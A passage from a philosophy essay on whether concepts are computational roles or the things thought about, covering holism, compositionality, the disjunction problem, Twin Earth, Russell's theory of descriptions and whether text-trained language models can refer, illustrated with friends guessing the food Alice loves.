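Some role theorists accept holism. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, holds that the meaning of an expression is its role in the complete system of expressions. A more common reply is that people's concepts are similar enough for them to communicate. The distance of 0.18 is fairly small, since the maximum is 1, and it falls to 0.06 once Cara hears about today's order.

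But similarity can't simply replace sameness. Suppose we count two concepts as the same if the distance between them is less than 0.2, and a third friend, Eve, gives the foods 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05. Eve's distance from Cara is 0.15, so they share a concept, and so do Cara and Dev. But Eve's distance from Dev is 0.33, so those two don't share it. If Eve's concept is the same as Cara's and Cara's is the same as Dev's, then Eve's should be the same as Dev's. The defender therefore has to give up sameness and speak only of degrees of similarity.

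Fodor and Lepore have a deeper objection to the appeal to similarity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a married couple. The spouses seem to mean similar things by "cat" because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. But they share these beliefs only if they mean the same thing by "mammal" and "pet", and a holist has to deny that they do.

Our calculation has the same weakness. We subtracted Dev's number for ramen from Cara's. If we had matched her ramen with his pizza and her pizza with his ramen, the distance would have been 0.83. The natural reason for matching ramen with ramen is that both friends are thinking about the same dish, but then we are using reference to compare the roles.

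The other main reply is to count only some inferences as part of the role. Cara and Dev give different probabilities, but both would infer "Alice loves ramen" from "The food Alice loves is ramen". Perhaps the concept requires only inferences of this kind.

Fodor and Lepore answer that the defender then needs a principled way to separate inferences that belong to the meaning from those that depend on beliefs about the world. This is the analytic-synthetic distinction, which W. V. Quine attacked in 1951. Many philosophers have since become more hopeful that some version of it can work, but it remains controversial.

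This answer is less effective against a phrase than against a single word. Block (1993) points out in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* that Fodor and Lepore themselves accept that the inference from "brown cow" to "brown" is analytic because it only repeats a word. The inference from "The food Alice loves is ramen" to "Alice loves ramen" is similar. But Cara and Dev share the phrase only if they also share "Alice", "loves" and "food", so we still need an account of the parts.

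Block doubts that analytic inferences can distinguish the role of one word from that of another. "Cats are grown-up kittens" may be true by definition, but so may "Dogs are grown-up puppies". The sentences have the same form, so we can't use them to distinguish the role of "cat" from that of "dog". Adding that cats are feline and dogs are canine doesn't help unless something else distinguishes "feline" from "canine".

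We could also loosen the connection between a role and the inferences that someone actually makes. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami counts only the beliefs that matter in a particular conversation. When a host offers sugar for the coffee, it matters that sugar is sweet, but most of what the guests believe about sugar doesn't. This helps less when Cara and Dev discuss what Alice loves, because that is what they disagree about.

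Robert Brandom looks instead at the inferences that people *should* make, which vary with the facts rather than with people's opinions. For example, whether we should infer that a gold ring is worth less than a platinum ring of the same weight depends on the market, but the meaning of "gold" doesn't seem to change with its price.

### Composition and the pet fish

Suppose a waiter brings a covered dish. Cara gives it a 0.5 probability of being vegetarian and a 0.5 probability of being a food Alice loves. How likely is it to be a vegetarian food that Alice loves?

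These two numbers don't determine the answer. Suppose Cara is now certain that Alice loves ramen and nothing else. If she thinks the dish is equally likely to be pork ramen or a green salad, the answer is 0. If she thinks it is equally likely to be vegetable ramen or ham pizza, the answer is 0.5. It can't be higher than 0.5, because every vegetarian food that Alice loves is vegetarian. If two claims have probabilities p and q, the probability that both are true can be as low as p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and as high as the smaller of p and q.

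This is a problem because of the principle of compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the principle this way: the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts fully determine its meaning. Fodor and Lepore (1991), in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, use it in an argument that we can summarise in three steps:

1. The parts of a complex concept and the way they combine determine the whole concept.
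2. The roles of the parts and the way they combine do not determine the role of the whole.
3. Therefore, concepts are not roles.

Their example for the second premise is "brown cow". Suppose someone believes that there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, including just ten brown cows. She thinks that nine of the brown cows are dangerous and that no other cow or brown thing is. For her, the probability of being dangerous is 0.9% for a cow and 0.9% for a brown thing, but 90% for a brown cow. The 90% comes from her beliefs about brown cows, and she could have had the concepts "brown" and "cow" without those beliefs.

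The best-known example is the pet fish. If people hear that something is a pet fish, they can usually infer that it weighs less than three ounces. They can't infer this if they hear only that it's a pet, since many pets are dogs, or only that it's a fish. Typical features don't combine by any simple rule, which is a problem for the view that concepts are prototypes (sets of typical features). Some complex concepts, such as "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday", don't seem to have a prototype at all.

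Some researchers had suggested that prototypes combine in all but fairly exotic cases. In *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish* (1996), Fodor and Lepore address that suggestion and maintain that concepts still can't be prototypes.

Block replies that Fodor and Lepore have compared single probabilities, although Field's theory gives each sentence a whole table of them. Let A be "This dish is vegetarian" and B be "Alice loves this dish". The role of A includes its probability given every other sentence, and B is one of those sentences. The standard rule for conjunctions is

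P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

Let C be what Cara believes about the covered dish. If she believes it is either pork ramen or salad, then P(A | B and C) is 0, because the only one of the two that Alice loves contains pork, and the probability of both A and B is 0 × 0.5 = 0. If she believes it is either vegetable ramen or ham pizza, then P(A | B and C) is 1, and the probability of both is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. This multiplication rule works for any C, so the complete tables for A and B determine the complete table for "A and B".

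Block proposes that the role of the word "water" is a collection of the roles of all the sentences that contain it. We could then find the role of "Water floats ships" by searching that collection. He calls this "hyper-compositionality" because the role of each part already includes everything about the wholes it could belong to.

Fodor and Lepore object that this makes every inference analytic, which they call "perfectly mad". Block answers that the only reason they have given for this objection is their rejection of holism. If he is right, the composition objection adds nothing to the holism objection. But people's ability to understand new sentences was one of the main reasons to accept compositionality, and Block concedes that his proposal doesn't explain it. He says that we need a separate theory of how people represent the meanings of words.

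Others question how strict the principle of compositionality has to be. McCullagh argues that Fodor and Lepore assume an atomistic version of it. A weaker version, which he calls finitistic, would let the inference from "is a brown cow" to "is dangerous" be one of the starting points from which we derive other meanings. Del Pinal defends compositionality but argues that a word's meaning can include parts that do not help determine what the word applies to. These parts still play a role when some words combine.

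Probabilistic programs offer a more natural solution. A program for the covered dish could pick a dish, then test whether it is vegetarian and whether Alice loves it. For "vegetarian food that Alice loves", the dish would have to pass both tests. No dish passes both if the program picks between pork ramen and salad, but if it picks between vegetable ramen and ham pizza, about half the runs will pick a dish that does.

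The two tests are the same in each case. Only the line that picks the dish differs, and that line represents Cara's beliefs about what is under the cover. Similarly, a program could contain general information about animals and where people keep them, and use it to work out that pet fish are usually light without including this in its tests for pets and for fish.

However, the tests that combine here return true or false, as Frege's concepts do, and the probabilities come from applying them to a model of the world. This somewhat supports Fodor's view, given in an interview with Jönsson and Brinck (2005), that reference "looks like the only thing that does compose". A role theorist can reply that a test is still a computation, not a dish or a set of dishes. But then she has to explain what makes it a test for ramen rather than for anything that looks like ramen.

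### Error and the disjunction problem

Suppose that a network has a unit that responds strongly to horses, but on dark nights it also responds to cows. We would like to say that the unit represents horses and that its response to a cow is a mistake. The role account seems to rule this out:

1. If a concept is the function that a system computes, it applies to whatever gets a high value from that function.
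2. The function gives a high value to horses and to cows in the dark.
3. Therefore, the concept applies to cows in the dark as well as to horses, and the response to a cow is correct.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the concept seems to mean "horse *or* cow in the dark". We could treat any other apparent mistake the same way, by adding its object to the things the concept applies to. If Cara's function gave pizza a high value, pizza would be part of what she meant by "the food Alice loves", and she couldn't be wrong about it.

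The problem affects anyone who tries to work out what a unit represents from what it responds to. A researcher who wants a unit that is active when, and only when, there is a horse might reject this one or decide that it has two meanings, when it may have one meaning and sometimes misfire. Correlations are even less helpful with Santa Claus, because nobody can check whether a unit is active when he is present.

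A role theorist's best reply is that we have looked at only part of the role. The observer's response to the dark shape also affects what she expects next. Suppose someone is about to shine a torch on the animal. If the observer thinks a plain brown coat and black and white patches are equally likely, "horse or cow in the dark" may describe her state accurately, and she has made no mistake. But if she confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow, she was wrong.

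On this view, only predictions can be right or wrong. We group things as horses because this helps us predict how they will look in daylight or whether they will eat a carrot. Once we know everything about an animal that the word "horse" could have helped us predict, it makes no further difference whether we call it a horse.

This reply allows the observer to be wrong even if the cow wanders off before anyone fetches a torch, because a role includes what would have happened. But it works only if we can say what she predicted. She may have expected to see a horse, or anything that looks like one by torchlight. If the role theorist describes the prediction as a pattern of light reaching her eyes, the observer can be wrong about that pattern, but it is less clear that she can be wrong about horses.

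Language models make this difficulty easier to see. Suppose a model has read many pages that wrongly say Alice loves pizza. When it reaches the words "Alice loves" on another such page, it gives "pizza" a high probability and correctly predicts the next word, although the sentence is false. If only its predictions can be wrong, the model has made no mistake. A role theorist could conclude that the model represents only what people write about Alice's food, but this would be a large concession for someone who wants to explain how text can give a model the concept "the food Alice loves".

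In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must affect the concept's role in the network's predictions. He thinks researchers have often neglected the second.

David Bau and colleagues linked a unit in a neural network to aeroplanes if the part of an image it responded to overlapped enough with the part people had marked as an aeroplane. The overlap had to be more than 4% of the total area the two parts covered. They linked up to 37 units in one network to aeroplanes this way. But follow-up research on image classifiers found that removing units had little effect on overall performance, and reduced performance on particular classes by only about 8% on average, though by 50%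 in one case.

Even the second condition doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because a unit that responds to horses and to cows in the dark could meet both conditions for "horse or cow in the dark".

The choice of examples matters for concept activation vectors, as it did with the noodles that always came in bowls. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of images, a vector meant to represent basketballs may represent the color orange instead.

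Freiesleben argues that neural networks approximate the best possible predictor of the labels in their data. We could also count a network's departures from that predictor as errors, but this standard depends on the labels. If people had labelled every cow in the dark as a horse, the best predictor would label those cows as horses too. Some philosophers look for a standard in what evolution or training selected a detector to do, but then we can't tell what it represents from the function it computes now alone.

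### Twin Earth

In 1975, Hilary Putnam described a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like Earth. The difference is that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a substance with a complicated formula, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet can tell the two substances apart. A man called Oscar lives on Earth, and an exact duplicate of him lives on Twin Earth. When Oscar thinks about what he calls "water", he is thinking about H₂O, while his duplicate is thinking about XYZ. (We have to ignore the fact that human bodies contain water.)

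Putnam used the case to argue that what is in a speaker's head doesn't determine what his words refer to. Against the role account, we can put the argument like this:

1. Oscar's concept of water has the same internal role as his duplicate's.
2. Oscar's concept is about H₂O, and his duplicate's is about XYZ.
3. If two concepts are about different things, they are different concepts.
4. Therefore, a concept's internal role does not determine which concept it is.

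Cara could have a duplicate too, who gives the three foods the same probabilities but knows a different Alice, one who loves pizza. If both conclude "The food Alice loves is ramen", Cara is right and her duplicate is wrong. They have the same function from inputs to probabilities, but something outside their heads determines which Alice each is thinking about.

One reply uses long-armed roles, which extend beyond the skin. Lakes of H₂O are among the causes of Oscar's thoughts but not of his duplicate's, so their concepts have different long-armed roles. The argument then shows only that the short-armed role is not enough. But our earlier account of Dev needed the inputs to be ways of presenting a dish, because his probability for ramen depends on how someone describes it. If the inputs to a long-armed function are things in the world, the function would need to take both the dish and the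 way it is presented.

Block prefers the two-factor theory, which adds reference to the short-armed role. He calls content "narrow" if it depends only on what is inside the thinker, and "wide" if it also depends on the world. On his view, people can agree or disagree even when their narrow contents differ. If an announcer says that Bigbucks won the Kentucky Derby, listeners can learn who won without knowing how he thinks of the horse. How he thinks of it matters only for explaining his behaviour. Similarly, Cara and Dev can disagree about Alice's food, even though their functions differ, because they are thinking about the same Alice.

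The two-factor theory also helps Block answer the charge that he makes every inference analytic. Narrow content alone is neither true nor false, so it can't be true by definition. He borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen White, in which water is rare on Twin Earth and most of what people there call "liquid" consists of slippery grains. Their sentence "Water is a liquid" has the same narrow content as it does on Earth, but it is false. An inference can therefore be part of a role without being valid.

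The theory still has to explain how the two factors fit together. Fodor and Lepore ask why something couldn't have the narrow meaning of "water" but refer to the number four. One answer is that narrow content is a function from a thinker's surroundings to what she is thinking about. The function for "water" gives H₂O for Oscar's surroundings and XYZ for his duplicate's.

David Chalmers's "primary intensions" are a version of this idea. They depend only on what is inside the thinker, so Oscar and his duplicate share them. Inferential roles may help determine these functions, but Chalmers does not equate the two. A function from surroundings to substances also differs from the one we started with, which went from what Cara had heard and seen to probabilities.

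### The concept "horse"

Frege's view that concepts are functions led him to a puzzle. He thought that a function was incomplete, like the predicate "is a horse", which needs a name in front of it to make a sentence. He also held that no object is a concept. By his rule about phrases that begin with "the", the phrase "the concept *horse*" stands for an object, so he concluded that the concept *horse* is not a concept. The same reasoning would prevent us from using "the function c" to name Cara's concept. Frege blamed language for this result, but Terence Parsons has argued that he could have avoided it by allowing such phrases to refer to concepts. In modern mathematics, we can also treat a function as an object, namely the set of its pairs of inputs and outputs, and give it a name, so we can say which function Cara's concept is. But Frege made concepts incomplete so that they could combine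 with objects to form a thought, and if we put the name "ramen" next to the name of a set of pairs, we have only a list of two names, not the thought that ramen is a food Alice loves.

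## Identifying the concept with the thing thought about

Cara and Dev have different neural states and different probabilities, but they can still disagree about the food Alice loves, because both are thinking about the same thing. The reference account identifies their concept by that thing. But "the thing" could be a dish, a condition that the dish meets, or something that doesn't have to exist.

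### Three things Cara might be thinking about

The first candidate is ramen, meaning the kind of food and not a particular bowl of it.

The second is the condition of being the one food Alice loves. Ramen meets it now, but the condition would stay the same if another food met it or none did, just as the office of mayor stays the same when a new mayor is elected or the post is vacant.

The third candidate goes back to Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano held that every mental act is directed at an object, which philosophers call its intentional object. Someone who is afraid, for example, is afraid of something, even if it is a ghost. Brentano described this object as contained in the mental act, but that seems wrong when Cara wonders what food Alice loves, because she isn't wondering about the contents of her own mind.

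His student Alexius Meinong moved the objects out of the mind and held that some of them do not exist. In his *Theory of Objects* (1904), the golden mountain is golden and is a mountain, although no such mountain exists. By the same principle, if Alice loved no food, the food Alice loves would still be a food that Alice loves, so a Meinongian has to specify that she loves no *existing* food. Bertrand Russell objected that the existing golden mountain would then have to exist. Meinong replied that it is existent but does not exist, and Russell said he could see no difference between the two.

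Tim Crane accepts intentional objects but not Meinong's extra entities. In *The Objects of Thought* (2013), he argues that we can think about what doesn't exist without being related to some shadowy entity. A thought's object is roughly what the thinker would mention if asked what she was thinking about. Crane compares the term "intentional object" to "object" in grammar, which doesn't name a kind of thing either.

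This describes Cara's thoughts well, but it is less helpful for deciding whether two concepts are the same. If Alice loves no food, we can't check whether Cara and Dev are thinking about the same food by finding it. We could ask them and compare their answers, but then we would be comparing how they think, which is what the computational-role account does.

### Concepts that nobody can eat

If the concept "the food Alice loves" is ramen itself, then the concept contains noodles. Philosophers have seriously defended something close to this view. Frege wrote to Russell in 1904 that Mont Blanc with its snowfields is not a part of the thought that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 metres high. Russell answered that the mountain, snowfields and all, is part of what we assert. He meant that it is part of the proposition, not of anything in a person's head. Philosophers who agree with him sometimes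 model this proposition as an ordered pair of the mountain and the property of being more than 4,000 metres high.

The sober form of the reference account needs none of this, because it makes only the claim about individuation and leaves identity open. Frege had shown how to make such a claim in an earlier book on arithmetic, where he considered this principle about directions:

the direction of line a = the direction of line b if and only if a is parallel to b

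The principle tells us when two lines have the same direction, but nobody infers that a direction is a line. If s and t are two representations, in one head or in two, the reference account can say in the same way:

the concept s expresses = the concept t expresses if and only if s and t have the same referent

Concepts, then, are not dishes, just as directions are not lines. Cara and Dev share a concept whatever probabilities they assign, and Cara keeps hers when she changes her mind.

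We still have to decide whether the referent is the food or the condition. A friend who doesn't notice that Alice's taste has changed seems to keep the same concept. If ramen determined that concept, the friend would lose it without noticing. So the condition is the better candidate for a phrase like this one, even if the food is the better candidate for the single word "ramen".

### How a description picks something out

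Russell worked out in *On Denoting* (1905) what a sentence with such a phrase says. Let Fx mean "x is a food and Alice loves x", and let G be any further property, such as containing pork. "The food Alice loves is G" then becomes

∃x [Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx]

In words, Alice loves exactly one food, and that food is G. The sentence is therefore false if Alice loves no food, if she loves more than one, or if she loves just one that isn't G.

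The analysis also explains an ambiguity in "The food Alice loves isn't G". The negation may apply to the whole formula or only to the last part, Gx. If Alice loves no food, the first reading is true and the second is false. P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that ordinary speakers wouldn't call the original sentence false in that case. They would say the question of its truth doesn't arise, because the speaker wrongly assumed there was such a food.

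Ramen does not occur in Russell's formula. The formula is true only if exactly one thing meets a condition built from Alice, loving and food. So even a philosopher who holds that Mont Blanc itself can be part of a proposition can deny that ramen is part of this one. This helps with composition, because we can replace Alice with Ben to get a new condition, which pizza meets.

We can write the phrase's intension as a function f from situations to foods. If Alice loves exactly one food in a situation w, then f(w) is that food. Otherwise, f(w) is nothing. The table compares the phrase with two other expressions.

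| Situation | "the food Alice loves" | "the cheapest dish on the menu" | "ramen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | ramen | ramen | ramen |
| Alice loves only pizza | pizza | ramen | ramen |
| Pizza costs the least | ramen | pizza | ramen |
| Alice loves no food | nothing | ramen | ramen |
| Alice loves both ramen and pizza | nothing | ramen | ramen |

The last column never changes. Saul Kripke called expressions of this kind rigid designators and argued that names are rigid while most descriptions aren't.

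Unlike the functions of the role account, f takes a whole situation and returns a food, and nobody's opinion has any effect on it.

### Cara and the cold pizza

Keith Donnellan argued in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966) that people often use descriptions in a way Russell's analysis misses. Suppose Cara sees Alice happily eating pizza, concludes that this is what Alice loves, and says, "The food Alice loves is cold." The pizza is cold, but Alice has also ordered ramen, which is still steaming.

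On Russell's analysis, what Cara said is false, because the food Alice loves is ramen and the ramen is hot. Donnellan would say that Cara used the phrase referentially, to draw her listeners' attention to a dish she already had in mind, and that she said something true about the pizza. The stranger who knows only that Alice loves exactly one food has no dish in mind. If he says that the food Alice loves must be delicious, he uses the phrase attributively, for whatever fits it. Donnellan's example is "Smith's murderer is insane". A detective who says this on finding the body, with no suspect, uses "Smith's murderer" attributively. If he says it in court about the man in the dock, he uses it referentially, even if the man turns out to be innocent.

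Kripke replied in 1977 that we should distinguish what a speaker refers to from what her words refer to. In his example, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and say that Jones is raking the leaves. They are talking about Smith, but nobody concludes that the name "Jones" sometimes means Smith. Cara seems to make the same kind of mistake. Dev can answer, "No, that's the pizza. The food she loves is over there, and it's hot," and he seems to use her phrase correctly.

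Kripke's reply may well save Russell's account of the words, but it leaves open what Cara is thinking about. After seeing the pizza, she thinks that the food Alice loves is cold and decides to send it back to the kitchen. Her thought is now connected to both the pizza, which she can see, and the ramen, which fits her description. A reference theorist has to say which connection determines what the thought is about, and may have to say that Cara has two thoughts and hasn't noticed.

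### Wanting the food and knowing it

"Cara wants the food Alice loves" has two readings, and Russell's formula can show both. On the first, a particular food is the only one Alice loves, and Cara wants that food:

∃x [Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Cara wants x]

This would be true if Cara had a craving for ramen and had never heard of Alice. On the second reading, the description belongs to what she wants:

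Cara wants it to be the case that ∃x [Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Cara gets x]

This would be true if Cara trusted Alice's taste and wanted to try whatever Alice loves, even if she wrongly ordered pizza as a result. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about what is said). W. V. Quine illustrated the difference with a man who wants a sloop. He may want a particular boat, or he may want only "relief from slooplessness".

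On the first reading, we can replace "the food Alice loves" with "the cheapest dish on the menu" and the sentence stays true, but on the second we can't, because the two conditions differ and Cara may care about only one of them.

Most listeners would take "Cara knows the food Alice loves" to mean that Cara knows what food Alice loves, though it could also mean that she is familiar with ramen. German uses *wissen* for the first meaning and *kennen* for the second. Linguists call "the food Alice loves" a concealed question when it means "what food Alice loves". Someone who has eaten ramen for years may not know that it is the food Alice loves.

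We can explain the difference simply with the function f. Cara knows the food Alice loves if f(w) is the same food in every situation w that her knowledge leaves open, including the actual one. Her knowledge leaves open situations in which f(w) is pizza or salad, so she doesn't know. If she could rule those out, she would know an answer, that the food Alice loves is ramen. She still might not know the cheapest dish on the menu.

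Sentences about change support the same conclusion. "The food Alice loves has changed" can be true even if the recipe for ramen hasn't changed. It means f now gives a different food than it gave before. Barbara Partee noticed this pattern in the 1970s in sentences about temperature. If the temperature is ninety and the temperature is rising, it doesn't follow that ninety is rising.

### What connects a thought to ramen

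We can use Russell's analysis to work out what "the food Alice loves" picks out once we know what "Alice", "loves" and "food" are about. He thought ordinary names were short for descriptions, so "Alice" might be short for "the woman who sits opposite me". But then we have to explain what the words in that description are about. At some point, a word or a thought needs a connection to the world that isn't another description.

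In lectures he gave in 1970, Kripke argued that a name refers to someone because of its causal history. Many people can say only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others, yet they refer to Feynman when they use his name. They can do this because somebody gave him the name and it passed from speaker to speaker. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply a version of this idea to machines. In their example, a neural network called SmartCredit gives a woman named Lucie the number 550, and the bank turns down her mortgage application. Lucie asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The calculations alone can't explain this, because the same program, trained on other data, could have predicted people's favourite films. The network became a credit assessor because its designers trained it on the scores that human assessors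 had given in millions of past cases.

Causation alone can't determine what a thought is about, because a thought has too many causes. The cook, the menu and the light in the restaurant all helped to cause Cara's thought about ramen. Sometimes the referent isn't a cause at all. In the philosopher Dennis Stampe's example of a barometer, a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, so the reading can represent the storm although neither causes the other.

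*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) summarises Fodor's way of deciding which of a thought's causes the thought is about. Zebras cause thoughts of zebras, and so do mules painted with stripes, but the mules do so only because zebras do. If zebras stopped causing these thoughts, painted mules would stop too, but zebras would go on causing them even if people learned to spot the paint. Fodor concluded that the thoughts are about zebras. His theory would deal in the same way with the case of horses and cows in the dark, which made trouble for the role account.

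Informational theories start from reliability instead. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and suitable background conditions, its probability is 1. Suppose a state of Dev's brain becomes active when he smells ramen, but in 5 cases out of 100 the smell comes from some other noodle soup. The probability of ramen given the state is then 0.95, so by Dretske's definition the state doesn't carry the information that ramen is nearby. We could relax the definition to require only that the state raise the probability of ramen. But the state also raises the probability of noodle soup, to 1, so information alone gives us no reason to prefer "ramen" to "noodle soup".

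A third group of theories is based on what a state is *for*. Hearts make noise and pump blood, but animals with hearts survived because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others apply this idea to representation, an approach called teleosemantics. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and toads with these states caught more flies. If a pebble on a string sets off the state, the state has failed to do what it is for, so the toad has made a mistake. A state can misfire most of the time without losing its function. Many animals panic at shadows, for example, because a hundred false alarms harm them less than one missed predator.

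The theory leaves open what exactly the toad's state represents. Toads caught flies by catching small, dark, moving things, so natural selection would have favoured a detector of either in the same circumstances. Neander argues that the state represents small, dark, moving things, while others say it represents flies or toad food.

The fourth proposal is structural correspondence, discussed earlier with the vectors for colour words. Most people who use this idea now combine it with a causal link or a function, because arrangements are too easy to match. Structural correspondence alone might be enough for a word like "and", which doesn't need a referent.

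### A model that has only read about ramen

A language model trained on text has never smelled or eaten ramen. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a similar problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese could look up word after word and find only more Chinese characters.

Bender and Koller press this point against language models, and we can set out their argument, adapted to our example, in three steps:

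1. To know what "ramen" means is to know how the word relates to something that isn't a word.
2. Text contains only words and the patterns in which they occur.
3. Therefore, a system that learns only from text cannot learn what "ramen" means.

Bender and Koller (2020) take meaning to be the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They also predicted that the octopus in their thought experiment would be unable to help when one of the castaways asked how to build a coconut catapult. Their argument doesn't depend on this prediction, which looks weak because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suppose that the octopus replies so well that the castaways never notice the difference. Its messages still seem to mean something only because the two people reading them have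 handled coconuts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's vectors are in the same position. They first distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. A representation of ramen might be linked to memories of its taste, to other words such as "noodles", to entries in a database, to what another speaker means in conversation, or to ramen itself. They argue that only the last of these, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem, since the others connect representations with more representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them on this point but believes that the problem remains unsolved.

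The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) combines three of the proposals above into two conditions for referential grounding. A state must have suitable causal and informational relations to the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is easier to meet. Cooks make ramen, people eat it and write about it, and their texts shape the model. The chain is long, but so are many human ones. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because of what others have told them. Those people have seen metal and felt heat, and can build on that, while the model's connections all run through text. In a later summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this difference is substantial, but they don't think it removes the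 link.

The uranium case also raises an objection to Bender and Koller's argument. They ask whether a model could work out the relation between "ramen" and ramen from text, but on a causal theory, nobody has to work out that relation to refer to ramen. The man who knows only that Feynman was a physicist couldn't pick him out in a photograph, but he refers to Feynman because of where he got the name. Kripke's theory was not meant to show that the man knows much, though, so Bender and Koller could grant that the model's word refers to ramen and still deny that the model understands it.

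### What training selects for

The second condition is harder to meet, because training a model to predict the next word seems to give its states a function that concerns only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that training can also select for a further function. Their clearest case is the training developers do after a model has learned to predict text, in which people choose the better of two answers and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those they chose.

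Suppose the judges care only about truth. The model answers a question about ramen broth twice, once with "pork bones" and once with "orange juice". The judges prefer the first answer, and training strengthens the states that led to it. Over many questions, training will preserve some states because they carry information about ramen that makes the model's answers true. Those states now have a function that depends on ramen and not just on text. If one of them later leads to a false answer about ramen, it has failed to perform that function, so the model has misrepresented ramen.

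The weak point is that the judges can be wrong. Suppose they all believe that ramen noodles get their yellow colour from egg, when it usually comes from alkaline salts. They will reward "egg". Training follows the judges' opinion when it differs from the truth, and when the two agree, both explain equally well why a state survived. The same problem arose with the toad, whose state could be about flies or small dark things. The model's state could be about what is true of ramen or what judges believe about ramen. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that philosophers have worried too much about such indeterminacy and should treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be fair for the toad, since either answer explains how it catches flies, but the choice matters more for the model because it determines whether "egg" was a mistake.

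They argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough without any judges. Their best evidence comes from board games. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or a board. Probes could then read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited these activations, the model's moves changed to fit the edited board. Training plausibly kept these states because they track the board, since a legal move depends on where the pieces are. But a list of legal moves is always correct about its own game, unlike the pages that wrongly said Alice loves pizza.

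On this account, a camera or a robot body isn't enough by itself, because a model trained to predict images may track only patterns of pixels. Training must have kept some of the model's states because the information they carried led to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer robot models that learn from images, bodily positions and the results of their movements together, which makes it easier to say what their states are for. Goldstein and Levinstein give cameras more weight. They argue that a sceptical conclusion about text-only models would matter little, because many current models also take in images.

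*Meaning and understanding in large language models*, a paper from 2023, discusses what a model gains from grounding if grounding isn't evidence of understanding. The model seems to gain a standard by which its states can be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim no more than this, which is less than most people want from a mind. Goldstein and Levinstein even allow that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some conditions on representation to some degree.

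### Reference by hypothesis

Goldstein and Levinstein have another reply to the octopus argument. Scientists refer to particles they have never seen by forming hypotheses about what causes the things they do see. A capable model might likewise form hypotheses about what causes the text it is trained on. It might in effect represent ramen as whatever people have in front of them when they write about broth, noodles and chopsticks the way they do.

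They cite experiments by Adam Shai and colleagues as support. The researchers generated sequences from a process that moves between hidden states, and trained networks of the kind used in language models on those sequences alone. The networks' activations came to represent how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. So, at least in small artificial cases, a network can learn about a hidden process from its output alone.

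But the hypothesis about ramen is a description, and it picks out ramen only if "people", "write" and "in front of" already refer to the right things. Some of a scientist's words are connected to the world in ways that don't depend on her theory, and a model needs such connections too. So this reply can explain how a model that already refers to some things comes to refer to others, but it probably can't explain how the model refers to anything in the first place.

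### Do only chatbots refer?

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) separates two questions that the octopus argument treats as one. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, such as "buying a car" implying "buying a vehicle", while referential semantics concerns relations between text and the world. He argues that almost everyone should grant that models have inferential semantics, since models can't have memorised every inference they make.

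He then criticises the view that only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer, which he attributes to the 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*. If a model is already so good that this training leaves it unchanged, this view implies that the model refers to ramen after training, but an identical copy saved beforehand doesn't. He finds this absurd, especially as people copy models constantly.

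The objection is weaker than it looks. Anyone who accepts the Twin Earth argument already believes that two internally identical things can refer to different substances. A model that training leaves unchanged has still passed a test, much as the heart keeps its function in a species that has barely changed for a million years. And according to the published paper, prediction alone can sometimes be enough.

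As his own evidence for reference, Søgaard points out that researchers can match the vectors of an English model with those of a German one without a dictionary, because the two sets are arranged similarly. He argues that this would be impossible if models learned only relations within a language. Such a match links the word "noodle" to the word "Nudel", but it doesn't link either word to actual noodles. He calls this weak reference, which is reference to another representation of the world, and distinguishes it from strong reference, which is reference to the world itself. He concludes that models and chatbots have both kinds of semantics and that different words get their referents in different ways. The arrangement of the vectors may be enough to fix what colour words refer to, while names depend more on chains of communication.

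"The food Alice loves" needs more than one of these ways. The model encountered "food", "loves" and "ramen" many times in training, in text written partly by people who have eaten ramen. It has no such history with this Alice, who first appears when it reads "Alice loves ramen." If a user is writing about her friend, the model can pick up the name from the user, as Kripke's speakers do from each other. In the binding experiments, the researchers made Alice up. The chain leading back from her name ends with someone inventing an example, so there is no food that she loves, even though the model answers "ramen".

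## What it costs to identify the concept with the thing thought about

Cara hasn't seen today's menu. She believes that the food Alice loves is expensive, because Alice has expensive taste in most things, and that the cheapest dish on the menu is not expensive. Both beliefs are about ramen, which costs $11. If a concept is the thing thought about, we can argue as follows:

1. "The food Alice loves" and "the cheapest dish on the menu" pick out the same thing, so they express the same concept.
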